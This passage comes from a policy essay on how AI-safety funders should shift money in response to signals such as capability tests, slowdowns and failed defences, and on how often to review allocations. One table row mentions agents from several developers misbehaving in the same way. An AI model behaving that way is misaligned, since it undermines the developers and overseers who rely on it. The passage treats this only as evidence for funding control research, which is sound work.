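| A model passes a realistic test of a dangerous ability | More quick defences against that danger |
| Agents from several developers misbehave in the same way | More work on controlling agents |
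| Progress slows on several measures, including for unreleased models | More projects that take years to finish |
| Use of a harmful system grows faster than its failure rate falls | More work on that present harm |
| A trial shows that a defence does not work | Less money for that defence, whatever the trend |

A slowdown gives work on future harms that takes a long time more chance to succeed, so it is not automatically a reason to move money to present harms. Funders should move much money in either direction only if a slowdown lasts and appears inside the laboratories as well as in public models. One record score, one resignation that attracts millions of readers, or a forecaster's shift of a few months is not enough evidence for such a move.

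Annual reviews alone are probably too slow. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months, 2.8-fold in six and 8-fold in a year. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the *International AI Safety Report* added shorter updates because its organisers found a yearly edition insufficient, and the first two came out about six weeks apart. But reviews can also be too frequent. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main safety tests from three months to six, because rushed tests were less thorough. Three months of growth can also be smaller than the measurement error, and researchers can't do good work if their funding is in doubt every quarter.

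A funder could check the signs every three months, reconsider the whole allocation once a year, and hold an extra review immediately after a serious incident or a passed test. It should guarantee long projects several years of funding and keep part of the budget free to reallocate. It should also write down the signs, and the change each would justify, before the results come in, because otherwise the people who run a programme will be tempted to explain away evidence against it.
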